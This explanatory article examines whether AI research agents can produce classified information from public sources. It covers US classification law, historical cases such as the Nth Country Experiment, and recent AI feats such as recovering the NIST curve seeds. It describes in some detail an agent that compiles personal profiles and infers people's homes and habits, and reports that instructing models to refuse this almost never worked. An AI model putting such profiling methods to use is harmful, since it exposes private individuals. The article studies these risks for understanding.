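# Can AI research agents produce classified information from public sources, and when does synthesis become restricted?

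## What is classified information, and how could an AI research agent produce it?

Classified information is information that a government requires people to keep secret because its release could harm national security. An AI research agent is an AI model that pursues a question over many steps by using tools such as web search, code and databases. Suppose a user asks an agent about a military programme. The agent opens a few thousand public pages and writes a ten-page report, and one paragraph matches a classified government document in every detail. Has the agent produced classified information?

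In the United States, whether information is classified depends first on its subject, because the country has two systems of secrecy. Most military, diplomatic and intelligence information becomes classified when an official decides to classify it. For nuclear weapons and nuclear materials, Congress defined what is secret by subject, so a fact can qualify before any official has seen it.

### Secrets that an official declares

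Most American government secrecy is based on presidential orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* (December 2010) lists twenty such orders since 1940, the last of them the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The Energy Department's rules on nuclear secrecy, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) in the Code of Federal Regulations, still cited that order in July 2026. Information classified under the order is usually called national security information.

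An official may classify something under the order only if four conditions hold together:

- The official has original classification authority, which is written permission to decide that something is secret in the first place.
- The government owns the information, controls it, or produced it, or somebody else produced it for the government.
- The information belongs to one of eight categories. They include military plans and weapons systems, intelligence sources and methods, foreign relations, and the vulnerabilities of infrastructure.
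- The official determines that unauthorised disclosure "reasonably could be expected to" damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

Ownership matters most in deciding whether the agent's report is classified. A private person's agent wrote it from public pages, so the government neither produced nor controls it, and no official has made a classification decision about it. On a plain reading, the report is not classified. The document in the safe can still be Secret, even though it contains the same fact. Under the order, even an unauthorised disclosure of "identical or similar information" does not automatically declassify anything, so a stranger's coincidental match is very unlikely to do so.

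The order's definition of information is limited to knowledge that the government owns, produced or controls, and it is hard to see how anyone controls a fact that an outsider worked out from newspapers. A government lawyer might argue that a secret fact stays the government's wherever it turns up, because the definition covers "any knowledge that can be communicated" and not just documents. In any case, the order's own sanctions reach only government employees and people tied to an agency, such as contractors, licensees and grantees.

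The rules are different when the person running the agent is an agency's contractor or grantee. If that person produces something that seems to need classification but has no authority to classify it, the order requires them to protect the material and send it promptly to the agency responsible for the subject, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. An analyst at a defence contractor could therefore have a classified report within a month, while a hobbyist who gave the same agent the same question would have an unclassified one.

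The order also bars officials from classifying information to hide a crime or spare an agency embarrassment, and requires them to leave information unclassified when there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. The classifying official must set a date or event for declassification, generally no more than ten years away and at most 25, with exceptions such as the identities of human sources.

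### Secrets that a statute defines by subject

Nuclear information has its own law, the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and replaced in 1954. The Act created a category called Restricted Data. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* defines it as all data on three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, which is chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only data that officials have declassified or removed from the category.

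That definition applies no matter who produced the data. In *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, Quist describes two features that no other American secret has. Information falls into the category without anyone having to classify it, a doctrine known as "born secret", and the government need not own the information. Quist also reads the Act as covering information that originates in other countries' nuclear programmes.

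The first draft of the 1946 Act, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945, was narrower. It would have restricted technical information and left basic nuclear science free. According to Quist, the two proved difficult to separate, and the final Act controlled both. The Energy Department's present rules partly restore the distinction. Officials presume that basic science, including theoretical and experimental physics, is unclassified, and that detailed designs of nuclear explosives are Restricted Data, even if the weapon has left service. They can depart from these presumptions in a particular case. New information that fits the statutory definition is presumed to be Restricted Data until the department's director of classification has ruled on it.

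If the agent's matching paragraph described the inside of a warhead, the user could not assume the paragraph was unclassified just because no official had ever looked at it.

Both systems use the same three levels, and the expected harm from disclosure determines which one applies.

| Level | National security information | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage to national security | Exceptionally grave damage, where the information is also vital to national security |
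| Secret | Serious damage to national security | Serious damage to national security |
| Confidential | Damage to national security | Undue risk to the common defence and security |

The wording differs most at the lowest level. "Undue risk" comes from the 1954 Act, which lets officials declassify nuclear information that the public can have without undue risk. According to Quist, Congress chose the phrase to loosen the 1946 test, which had allowed release only if it would not adversely affect the country's defence and security.

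The Energy Department's rules also forbid automatic declassification of documents that contain Restricted Data, so a weapon design from the 1950s stays secret until someone decides to declassify it. Despite its name, "Formerly Restricted Data" is still classified. It is information, mainly about the military use of nuclear weapons, that the Energy and Defense Departments have jointly moved into a category protected more like other defence secrets.

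### Original and derivative classification

The decisions described so far are original classification, in which an authorised official determines for the first time that a piece of information needs protection. Derivative classification is far more common. It occurs when somebody writes a new document that repeats, paraphrases or restates information that is already classified, and copies the markings across. This requires training but not original classification authority. Price (2017), in *National Archives*, reported that the government counted 39,240 original decisions and 55,206,368 derivative ones in the 2016 fiscal year, or about 1,400 derivative decisions for each original one. The figures are old, but they give an idea of the proportions.

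When an AI model summarises classified cables on a government network, the work is derivative classification, and the person who uses the summary has to carry the markings forward. It is less clear how to treat a paragraph that matches classified information but was written by an agent that read only public pages. Under the Obama administration's order, derivative classification includes "generating in new form information that is already classified", which seems to cover that paragraph. The rest of the definition weighs against this reading, because the new document takes its markings from its source, and none of the agent's sources had any.

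Government employees face tighter rules. Agencies keep classification guides that list which details of a subject are classified and at what level, and an employee can classify a document based on the guide alone, even if no source is marked classified. An intelligence analyst who runs an agent over public pages may therefore have to mark the result Secret because one line of it appears in a guide. Similarly, the nuclear rules require people with access to Restricted Data to get a review of any document in which they include potentially classified information from the open literature.

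### What a research agent adds to a model

A language model without tools answers from what it learned in training. That knowledge is broad, but it is unreliable on rare details and stops at a certain date, and the model usually cannot show where a claim came from. A research agent is the same kind of model, given tools and allowed to work through multiple steps.

An agent might be given a harmless job, such as finding out which rural railway stations in a country have lost the most trains since 1990. No single page has the answer. The agent searches for old timetables in archives and on enthusiasts' websites, including pages that appeared after the model's training ended. It writes code to extract the departure times from several hundred scanned tables and match up stations whose names have changed. It calculates the differences with a program, whereas a model working from memory would tend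 to guess. It keeps a record of what it has checked and which sources disagree, so it can work for hours and handle far more text than the model can take in at once. The operator can also run fifty copies, each covering one region, and have another copy merge the results.

A patient person with access to a library could do each of these steps. The agent can persist through the same slow work, and it has some familiarity with every field and language the sources involve. It also makes mistakes that a patient person might not. If it misreads a table early on, the error can carry through every later step and produce a wrong figure that is stated with confidence. Fifty copies of the same model may all misread the table in the same way.

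In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson of Princeton University asked, with nuclear secrets in mind, when an AI system's synthesis of information becomes classified. Developers need the answer to decide what to test before they release a model. Users may have a document without having been told whether it is classified, and governments have to judge whether anyone can now piece together a fact they still keep secret.

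### Four ways to arrive at a secret

"The agent reconstructed a secret" can describe four quite different pieces of work, and the law may treat them differently.

The simplest way for an agent to produce classified information is to find a secret that has already leaked, which requires no inference. By late 2010, WikiLeaks had published more than 600,000 classified cables and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service. A leak does not by itself declassify anything under either American classification system, although the Energy Department will consider declassifying nuclear information after a sufficiently authoritative or credible disclosure. What the agent retrieves is therefore still classified, even if it comes from a public page. The agent may not notice this, since a leaked table copied into a blog post looks like any other table.

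Compiling means gathering scattered facts into one place. For example, an agent might collect the opening hours of every public library in a country from several hundred websites into a table, which shows that one county has no library open on Sundays. Each entry was already public, but the pattern appears only when the entries are put together. Under the order, officials may classify a compilation that reveals something its separate items do not.

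An agent infers when it reaches a conclusion that appears in none of its sources. For example, an agent might try to work out where a bakery chain will open its next shop, which the chain has not announced. It finds an advertisement for bakers in a certain town, a planning application for a shopfront there and a photograph of an oven on a delivery lorry, and concludes that the shop will open in that town by spring. The agent may be wrong, because the oven could be for a rival. This uncertainty matters legally as well as practically, because anyone who does not already know the secret cannot tell a correct inference from a plausible mistake. It is also less clear that the compilation rule covers inference, because the order defines a compilation as an aggregation of "preexisting unclassified items", and the statement about the new shop did not exist until the agent wrote it.

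An agent can derive a result from known science with very little detective work. For example, a clockmaker might treat the length of a pendulum as a trade secret. Anyone can observe that the clock ticks once a second, which means a full swing there and back takes two seconds. For small swings, a pendulum of length *L* has a period *T* = 2π√(*L*/*g*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 metres per second squared. Rearranging gives *L* = *gT*²/4π², which comes to 0.994 metres. The agent needs no documents about the clockmaker to calculate this, and anyone can check the answer by building the pendulum.

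Under the executive order, work like this is mostly safe from classification. Officials may not classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security, and the government does not own calculations made by people outside it. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the statutory definition of Restricted Data does not exempt results that somebody calculated from a textbook.

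## What have people worked out from public sources alone?

In 1964 an American weapons laboratory began testing whether physicists could design an atomic bomb from published work. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate tried much the same thing for a term paper, and around 2003 a doctoral student in Virginia mapped the country's fibre-optic cables from public web pages. How close each effort came to a real secret is harder to establish than retellings suggest.

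### The Nth Country Experiment

After France became the fourth country to test a nuclear weapon in 1960, American analysts began to speak of the "Nth country problem", meaning that an unknown number of others might follow. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, ran an experiment on one part of the problem. According to the rules reprinted in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), the participants were to find out whether a few well-trained people, with modest effort and no classified information, could design a credible weapon powerful enough to matter in a small nation's foreign relations.

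David Dobson and David Pipkorn started half-time in May 1964, soon after finishing their doctorates. Robert Selden, a physicist serving in the Army, joined full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of them had worked on weapons, and Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics. At his interview, Selden brought up all the nuclear physics he knew and found it strange that the interviewer did not mind how little it was.

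The physicists could read anything unclassified, provided they recorded where each piece of information came from. They could also ask the laboratory's staff for calculations and experiments, but only in writing, because a staff member's expression might have revealed whether they were on the right track. The staff answered exactly what the physicists asked and volunteered nothing, so a correct answer could leave a mistaken approach uncorrected (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969, *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*).

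The isolation was good but not perfect. In the autumn of 1965, a secretary rushed around the department retrieving seminar notices that had gone out before anyone declassified them. The physicists could tell from the commotion that the subject was important to the laboratory. They logged several such incidents, most of them trivial. Dobson and Selden observed that they would have seen no significance in the same remarks from people who knew nothing about weapons.

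The laboratory had planned for the project to take one year. In the autumn of 1965 the physicists expected to need only another month or two, but they submitted their design in September 1966 and a full report that December, after two and a half years and about three person-years of work. They had picked the harder of the two known types of bomb, partly because it was the more interesting problem, and believed they could have finished the simpler type much sooner. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the work, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. People this able could therefore probably have done the task in less than three person-years.

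In April 1967 the laboratory ran a hypothetical test of the design, using its own calculations. The supervising committee gave the physicists a party with a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club".

Whether the design would have worked is still partly secret. In the uncensored parts of their critique, Eby and Germain wrote that Livermore's computer codes, which the physicists did not have, gave results that differed from two of the design's predicted figures, and that "confidence in the expected yield is unwarranted". The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) took this critique seriously. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, he argued that there was no evidence the design had succeeded, and suspected that any explosion would have been fairly small.

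Later releases make that position harder to defend. The National Security Archive (2025), a private research group that publishes declassified documents, posted the laboratory's 1969 report. In it, James Frank, who oversaw the technical side, told officials that the experiment had succeeded and that its success was unclassified. The group also posted a State Department briefing invitation that called the design "workable". The invitation adds little to Frank's statement, because his laboratory had done the calculations and the invitation's author had only heard the briefing already.

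Decades later, Dobson told journalists that after the final briefing at Livermore, Frank said the bomb would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". The timing is doubtful, because Dobson and colleagues record that the laboratory gave the designers the test results in April 1967, well before the briefings ended. Wellerstein also considers the phrase nearly meaningless, because it could cover a wide range of yields. The bomb would probably have exploded, but its designers could not have predicted its yield with much confidence.

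Officials treated the work as secret from its first day. According to the operating rules, the Atomic Energy Act required protection for the physicists' notebooks and for any "elaboration or deduction" from unclassified information. The physicists needed security clearances even for ideas they had produced themselves. Dobson and Selden then spent months briefing the Central Intelligence Agency, the State Department, the weapons laboratories and others. Almost every detail was Secret Restricted Data, apart from the facts that the experiment had used only unclassified sources and had succeeded.

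When the Energy Department released parts of the reports decades later, it cut the entire bibliography. Every publication in it was unclassified, but another designer would learn from the physicists' selection what to read.

### John Aristotle Phillips's term paper

In 1976 Phillips was a Princeton junior who needed a good mark in an arms control seminar taught by Harold Feiveson and the physicist Freeman Dyson. He decided to design an atomic bomb from public material. IFLScience, a popular science site, reports that he worked for several months from government publications and the university library. Lange writes in *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, a column in the university's alumni magazine, that Phillips filled one gap with a guess. The Princeton Alumni Weekly reports that, by Phillips's own account, he settled another question by telephoning a division head at the chemical company DuPont.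 His paper therefore relied on public documents and on an expert who confirmed at least one point.

Dyson gave Phillips an A. Zhang and Henderson quote the sweeping conclusion Phillips drew from his work: "if I could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could." That conclusion depends on whether his design would have worked. We Are The Mighty, a military entertainment site and not a strong source, reports that the physicist Frank Chilton thought it probably would. Lange recalls that people on campus argued about the question for months. Wellerstein makes the same criticism of Phillips's design as of the Livermore design, that people working from first principles have little reason to be confident that a weapon will perform as they expect. Dyson's mark does not settle whether the design would have worked, because he was grading a seminar paper. Chilton's reported opinion is better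 evidence, but still much weaker than the detailed calculations that Livermore ran for its own physicists.

Accounts also disagree about what the government did. Time magazine reported that the federal government had to classify the paper, and that the public information in it became a top-secret document once Phillips put it together. Zhang and Henderson likewise write that the government classified the work and made it illegal to distribute, though their article cites no classification decision. IFLScience reports that the Federal Bureau of Investigation confiscated the paper and a mock-up, and describes some of the information as only "possibly classified". Lange does not mention classification, and writes that Phillips and Dyson gladly went to the press to make the point that there were no secrets left.

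People have clearly embellished parts of the story. Lange writes that Pakistani officials telephoned for a copy and Phillips politely refused, but in Time's version, Pakistani agents tried to kidnap him.

The disagreement over classification may come partly from the "born secret" doctrine. If a government reviewer told Phillips that his paper contained Restricted Data, the reviewer would have been describing its status under the Act, and a journalist could easily have reported that the government had "classified" it. Energy Department witnesses quoted in a 1980 report to the U.S. Congress said that no statute forbids a private person from merely possessing such data, which makes a confiscation harder to explain. Without a document from the time, the safest conclusion is that officials took an interest in the paper and may have considered it secret.

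### Sean Gorman's map

Blumenfeld (2003), in the front-page Washington Post story *Dissertation Could Be Security Threat*, reported that Gorman, a doctoral student in public policy at George Mason University, had mapped American businesses and industries and overlaid the fibre-optic network that connects them. Blumenfeld wrote that Gorman could click on a bank in Manhattan and see who had communication lines running into it. All of his information came from public internet sites, according to Fox News' *Student Demonstrates That Some Information Is Too Much*.

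Blumenfeld's account suggests that Gorman was already working on his dissertation before the attacks of September 2001. He received his doctorate in 2004, so the project probably took several years. His professor had called it "tedious and unimportant", but after the attacks, companies wanted to seize it and government officials wanted to suppress it. Richard Clarke, who had recently left his post as the White House's chief adviser on cyberterrorism, suggested that Gorman hand in the dissertation and get his grade, after which "they both should burn it", as quoted in beSpacific's *Dissertation Raises Post 9/11 Security Concerns*.

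These reactions show that people with relevant knowledge took the map seriously, but not that it was accurate, since a wrong map of the same cables might have caused just as much alarm at first sight. The network's owners could have checked it line by line, but they had good reason to keep the result to themselves.

The dissertation was not burned. George Mason University (2003) issued a statement that August presenting a sponsored study of the internet's infrastructure, which extended Gorman's work, as an example of cooperation between government, companies and universities. Rappaport adds in *On the Map*, a profile in the university's magazine, that the Department of Homeland Security took an interest in the dissertation before Gorman published it, and that Gorman later founded a company.

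### Time, judgement and someone to check the answer

All of these people had access to information, but they needed long stretches of time for work that might lead nowhere. The most obvious effect of a research agent is to reduce that time. Livermore's physicists complained that they spent a great deal of time just wording their requests to the committee and interpreting the replies.

Judgement was harder to come by. Dobson and Selden recalled that a major part of their problem was to "come up with the right questions". They also had to decide which publications to trust. Someone at a briefing asked whether any document had been particularly misleading, but the government has released only the question. Even an accurate source can have deliberate gaps, which will mislead a reader who does not notice them. The Smyth report, the official history of the wartime bomb project, appeared three days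 after the bombing of Nagasaki, and Physics Today notes that its author had to cut it short in many areas for security.

Frank did not share Phillips's view that almost anyone could do this. When asked whether any three physicists would have succeeded, he suggested that they would not. The laboratory hired selectively, and he placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Livermore ran the experiment only once, with people it had selected for independent research, so the result is poor evidence of what an average team could do.

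Checking the answer was the hardest part for anyone outside the government. Livermore could compare its physicists' work with codes based on real weapons experience. Phillips had a professor's grade and some outside opinions, and Gorman had officials' alarmed reactions. Anyone who knows the answer reveals something by reacting, so Livermore insisted on written messages. The government had the same problem in 1979, when it tried to stop a magazine from publishing Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb and, in doing so, confirmed in court papers that the article was broadly correct.

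### From paper to a working weapon

Livermore excluded most of the work of building a bomb from its experiment by telling the physicists to assume they could have any material in any shape. Phillips had no nuclear material either. According to an estimate included in Frank's report, a plant able to make five to ten weapons a year would have needed about ten buildings and a staff of 400. The reactor and processing plants to supply its plutonium would have cost around $60 million at the time, plus $10 million a year to run.

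Manufacture also depends on tacit knowledge, the skills people learn through practice and from experienced colleagues. Frank told his audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a weapon, but that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer. The experiment's designers did not have to test whether a workshop could make their design. They believed their bomb was credible without a test, but saw no way to claim this for a hydrogen bomb. Wellerstein points out that American and Soviet designers got their confidence from thousands of test explosions.

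Gorman's map was much closer to ready for use. A saboteur would still have needed people and equipment, and parts of the map would have gone out of date as companies laid new cable. But a map can be used as it is, so an accurate compilation of places can be dangerous as soon as it is complete.

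## What can AI research agents reconstruct now?

Livermore's physicists and Sean Gorman spent years on their projects. Cases published in 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI models can now do some comparable work in minutes or hours. In one, a model discovered how the US government had chosen some unexplained numbers in 1997. In another, an agent inferred people's habits from posts that never mentioned them. What we can learn about secrets from such cases depends mostly on whether anyone could check the answer.

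### The seeds of the NIST curves

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a digital signature to make sure that the site really is the bank's. Many of these signatures use ECDSA, a method based on elliptic curves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted it in 2000, along with a list of recommended curves. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, gives the form of the main ones:

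*y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b* (mod *p*)

Here *p* is a large prime number, *b* is a constant, and "mod *p*" means that only the remainder after dividing by *p* counts. Cryptographers worried that someone who knew of a rare, weak type of curve could have chosen *b* to produce one.

NIST's procedure was supposed to prevent this. A curve's designer put an arbitrary 160-bit number, called a seed, through a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, and derived *b* from the result. The designer couldn't pick *b* directly, but could still try seeds until one produced a weak curve. The origin of the seeds therefore mattered, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied them "with no explanation or justification", according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). Cook notes that the NSA had also put a backdoor into another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

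The only clue came from the NSA's Jerry Solinas. When the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein asked him about the seeds in 2014, Solinas replied that he had hashed a humorous English sentence but could no longer remember it. Anthropic quotes a recollection that the sentence was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and that Bob Reiter, who wrote the code, had also forgotten the details. Solinas died in early 2023. That October, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a $12,288 bounty for the answer, tripled if the winners gave it to a nonprofit, according to *A Good Day for Cryptography* (Robinson, 2026).

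In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude, the company's AI model. The employee did not mention the theory about a sentence, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026). The omission may have helped, because people had spent years following Solinas's recollection, which was wrong. Claude solved the problem in less than half an hour, according to *Claude за полчаса раскрыл тайну чисел от АНБ* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site.

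Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, summarises the steps from Anthropic's post:

1. Claude guessed that a programmer in the 1990s would have used one of the random number generators that came with the C programming language. It wrote a program to look for traces of them in the seeds.
2. Some seeds had a zero as the first bit of every 32-bit block, which would happen by chance once in 5,810 times. A generator called lrand48 leaves that trace, because it outputs 31 bits of a 48-bit internal number.
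3. The seeds of the main curves preserved fewer bits of each output. Claude recovered the missing ones with lattice reduction, a standard mathematical technique for this kind of problem.
4. Claude then ran the generator backwards to find out how it had started.

The last step is possible because the generator is so simple. It keeps a 48-bit number *X* and updates it by the rule

*X*ₙ₊₁ = (*aX*ₙ + *c*) mod 2⁴⁸

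where *a* and *c* are fixed, published constants. Since *a* is odd, it has an inverse modulo 2⁴⁸, and the rule can be reversed:

*X*ₙ = *a*⁻¹(*X*ₙ₊₁ − *c*) mod 2⁴⁸

The C function that starts the generator sets 32 of the 48 bits to a number the programmer supplies and the other 16 to a fixed pattern. Claude stepped the generator back until that pattern appeared, and the other 32 bits were a clock time in seconds since the start of 1970.

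The program evidently read the clock, drew 20 bytes from the generator and tried them as a seed. If they did not give a valid curve, it drew the next 20. For P-256, one of the most widely used curves, the program started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd candidate. Valsorda (2026) reports these details in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. He checked the answer by writing and running his own version of the program, which produced the published seeds for all five main curves.

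Such a match can hardly be luck. The clock reading has 32 bits, and every published seed that Valsorda reproduced appeared by the 7,026th candidate in its run. Within the first 2¹³ (8,192) candidates of each run, the recipe can produce at most about 2³² × 2¹³ = 2⁴⁵ different seeds. There are 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds, so a random one would fit the recipe with a probability of about 2⁻¹¹⁵. Ten published seeds fit it, five from NIST and five from a related industry standard.

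Valsorda uses a similar calculation to argue against a backdoor. If the NSA could have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 usable candidates from each, it had about a billion choices, or 2³⁰. A technique that Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described for planting a weak curve relied on about 2⁷⁰ choices. As Antipov writes, the finding makes a backdoor much less plausible but doesn't disprove one mathematically, so Cook goes slightly too far in concluding that the curves were "not seeded with a backdoor". The program also passed over about half of the usable candidates, and nobody has explained why.

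The origin of the seeds was unexplained, but not necessarily classified. Solinas discussed it by email with an outsider. Steve Weis, who later worked on the solution at Anthropic, had asked NIST for its records on the curves under the Freedom of Information Act. NIST replied in 2019 that it "has no documents that are responsive", which Weis quotes in the correspondence published in *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*. The reply covers only NIST's files, so the NSA may have kept a record. Robinson's simpler explanation is that nobody could remember the origin and, if so, Claude recovered information the government had lost.

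### Historical ciphers

In the autumn of 2026, people also used general-purpose AI models to solve dozens of historical ciphers. The news agency AFP (2026) reported in *‘Mixed feelings’* that the engineer Carter Church had used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode, in six hours, an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people had used AI to crack most of the list since mid-September.

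The general's letter was more like a state secret than the seeds were, because its author meant to keep outsiders from reading it. But no government still protects it, so nobody had a reason to hide the answer or stay silent about whether it was right.

Like the seeds, the solution to a long enough cipher can be checked, because a wrong key usually produces nonsense. In the 1940s, the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how long a message has to be before only one key is likely to produce sensible text. The length is roughly the number of bits needed to specify the key, divided by the language's redundancy per letter. For a cipher that swaps the 26 letters, the key takes log₂(26!) ≈ 88 bits. English has about 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, so a message of about 28 letters is enough. Old diplomatic ciphers often had hundreds of symbols, so they need much more text.

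A shorter message may have several sensible readings, and a solver can't tell which is right. An agent that infers a fact from a few scattered clues has the same problem, and it usually has no formula for how many clues would be enough.

### Profiles from scattered posts

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that takes a person's name and workplace or university and compiles as much information about them as it can find on public pages.

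The agent, IcebergExplorer, works in a loop. A language model writes search queries based on what it has found so far. It scores the preview of each result for relevance, novelty and likely value, and opens only the promising pages. It then extracts the relevant text and images, checks that they concern the right person, and adds, corrects or deletes entries in a running file. At the end of each round, the model looks for conclusions that follow from several entries together and for gaps to fill with the next searches.

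The researchers first tested it on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, all first authors of papers at a recent conference. Reviewers checked every fact by hand. The researchers also gave the task to human experts and ordinary chatbots, with and without web search.

| Who did the search | Facts per person | Share correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93% | 21 minutes |
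| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| GPT-4o with web search | 7.6 | 71% | 13 seconds |
| GPT-4o without web search | 3.7 | 0% | 4 seconds |
| Human experts | 15.4 | 100% | 18 minutes |

GPT-4o got nothing right without the web, so the facts in its profiles came from searching, not from memory. It found about nine times as many facts inside the agent as with a simple web search. Most of that gain must have come from the repeated rounds of searching and filtering.

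The human experts found far fewer facts than the agent, but all of them were correct. With Gemini, the agent produced about 89 correct facts and 7 false ones per person, and with GPT-4.1 about 80 correct and 21 false. These errors would matter a great deal to someone who needed one particular fact, since a false entry looks just like a true one, though they might not matter to a stranger who wanted only a general picture of someone.

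A profile made with Gemini cost less than $3 and took 21 minutes on average. The figures in the paper's abstract, over 90% accuracy within ten minutes for under $3, combine different runs, and the faster results came from other models. The price is low either way. All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results probably understate what a newer agent could do.

In a second test, 30 volunteers from various occupations checked their own profiles. This is better evidence because they knew the truth even about matters that no website mentions. Using GPT-4.1, the agent found about 68 valid facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of what it reported. Three-quarters of them found information that somebody had published without their consent. About half the people in the study were academics, who have an unusual amount of public information about them, so Chen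 and colleagues accept that the results may be close to an upper limit.

One volunteer's profile shows how an agent can go from compiling public posts to inferring personal details. The volunteer shared hobbies on a public account, and no single post was sensitive. The agent noticed that many posts came from cafés around the volunteer's workplace in one city, that weekend posts regularly came from a second city, and that the volunteer often reviewed expensive restaurants in both. It inferred a weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. The volunteer was shocked and confirmed all of it.

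The researchers also tried to stop the agent by instructing the underlying models to refuse tasks that invade privacy, but the models almost never refused. The highest refusal rate was GPT-4o's, at 7% of requests in one of the four stages they tested.

Comparable public tests on military or infrastructure facts are hard to find. They would also be harder to run. Chen and colleagues could ask their volunteers whether a conclusion was right, but a researcher whose agent had worked out an air base's supply schedule would need the base to confirm it, and would have good reason not to publish the answer.

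### Calculating what nobody has published

An agent can also work out a secret by calculating from known science, and the models of late 2026 are very strong at this. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested models on 50 research calculations in theoretical physics whose solutions were unpublished, so a model could not look them up. GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of them, at an average cost of less than $3 each. A world expert would typically need up to a day for one. Graders initially marked several of the model's answers wrong, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions.

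An agent could now do many of the calculations that Livermore's physicists had to request from the laboratory's staff. But the problems in TheoPhysEval were well defined, so somebody had already decided what to calculate and what to assume. A high score on such problems is weak evidence that a model could work out which questions to ask, as Dobson and Selden had to.

Cryptography provides some evidence on less structured work. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found two new attacks, one on HAWK, a candidate for a future signature standard, and one on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a standard cipher. A researcher worked with the model for a week on the HAWK attack. Another researcher built software that let the model find the AES attack by itself. Neither result affected any system in use.

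CryptanalysisBench, a benchmark published that month, suggests that these were not flukes. Many of its 191 tasks require a model to break an encryption scheme. Five models broke 65% to 86% of the easier schemes and six to twelve full-strength ones, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Work like this could reproduce a secret without anyone outside the government realising it. If an intelligence agency had already discovered the weakness in HAWK and classified it, the model would have reconstructed classified information from a published design and some mathematics, and its developers would have announced it as a new discovery. This example is hypothetical, but any agency that studies ciphers in secret will sometimes find things before outsiders do.

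### Working out what developers removed from training

A developer can try to keep a model from knowing something by removing it from the training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could work out a fact that none of its training documents stated. In one experiment, they further trained a model only on distances between an unnamed city, labelled with a number, and cities with familiar names.

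In principle, the distances are enough to identify the city. One distance places it on a circle around a known city, a second narrows this to the two points where two circles cross, and a third usually decides between them. The model had no map and was trained on the distances one at a time, in separate documents. It could still identify the unnamed city as Paris and answer other questions about it, without examples in the prompt or written-out reasoning.

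The researchers got similar results with other hidden facts. A model shown only the results of individual coin flips could determine whether the coin was biased, and one shown only pairs of inputs and outputs could describe the function connecting them. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with complicated patterns. The experiments used 2024 models and tidy, repetitive data about a single hidden fact. Real documents would provide fewer clues and many more distractions. Even so, the Paris result shows that deleting every page that states a fact may not keep a model from learning it if other pages imply it.

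In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well deletion works on a realistic scale. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For some, they first removed documents related to biological threats from the training data. They used a list of keywords to flag documents, then a second AI model to judge the flagged documents. The filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

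The filtered models did poorly on questions about the missing subject and about as well as the others on everything else. They apparently did not infer the missing information from the remaining training data. The gap in their knowledge largely remained even after up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about the subject. But the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt.

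That last result matters most for research agents, because an agent with a search tool can read pages that were filtered out of its model's training data. A developer who wanted to keep information from an agent would have to filter its searches too, and the agent might still infer the information from pages that only imply it.

Later work suggests that filtering training data becomes more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In their largest models, filtering reduced medical ability about as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training computation would have. This somewhat eases the concern, raised by the Paris experiment, that larger models would infer whatever developers removed. But filtering does little to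 limit an agent that can look up the missing information.

### Answers that outsiders cannot check

Agents do well on problems with checkable answers partly because they can make many guesses and discard the bad ones. Cook points out that the search for the seeds took a lot of brute force and some cleverness in choosing what to try. Brute force worked because a wrong clock reading produces the wrong seed, and the program can detect that immediately.

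Many secrets give no such signal. If an agent concludes from shipping notices that a navy has postponed a submarine's refit by a year, no calculation can confirm it. The user could wait a year and see, but by then the postponement would be largely known.

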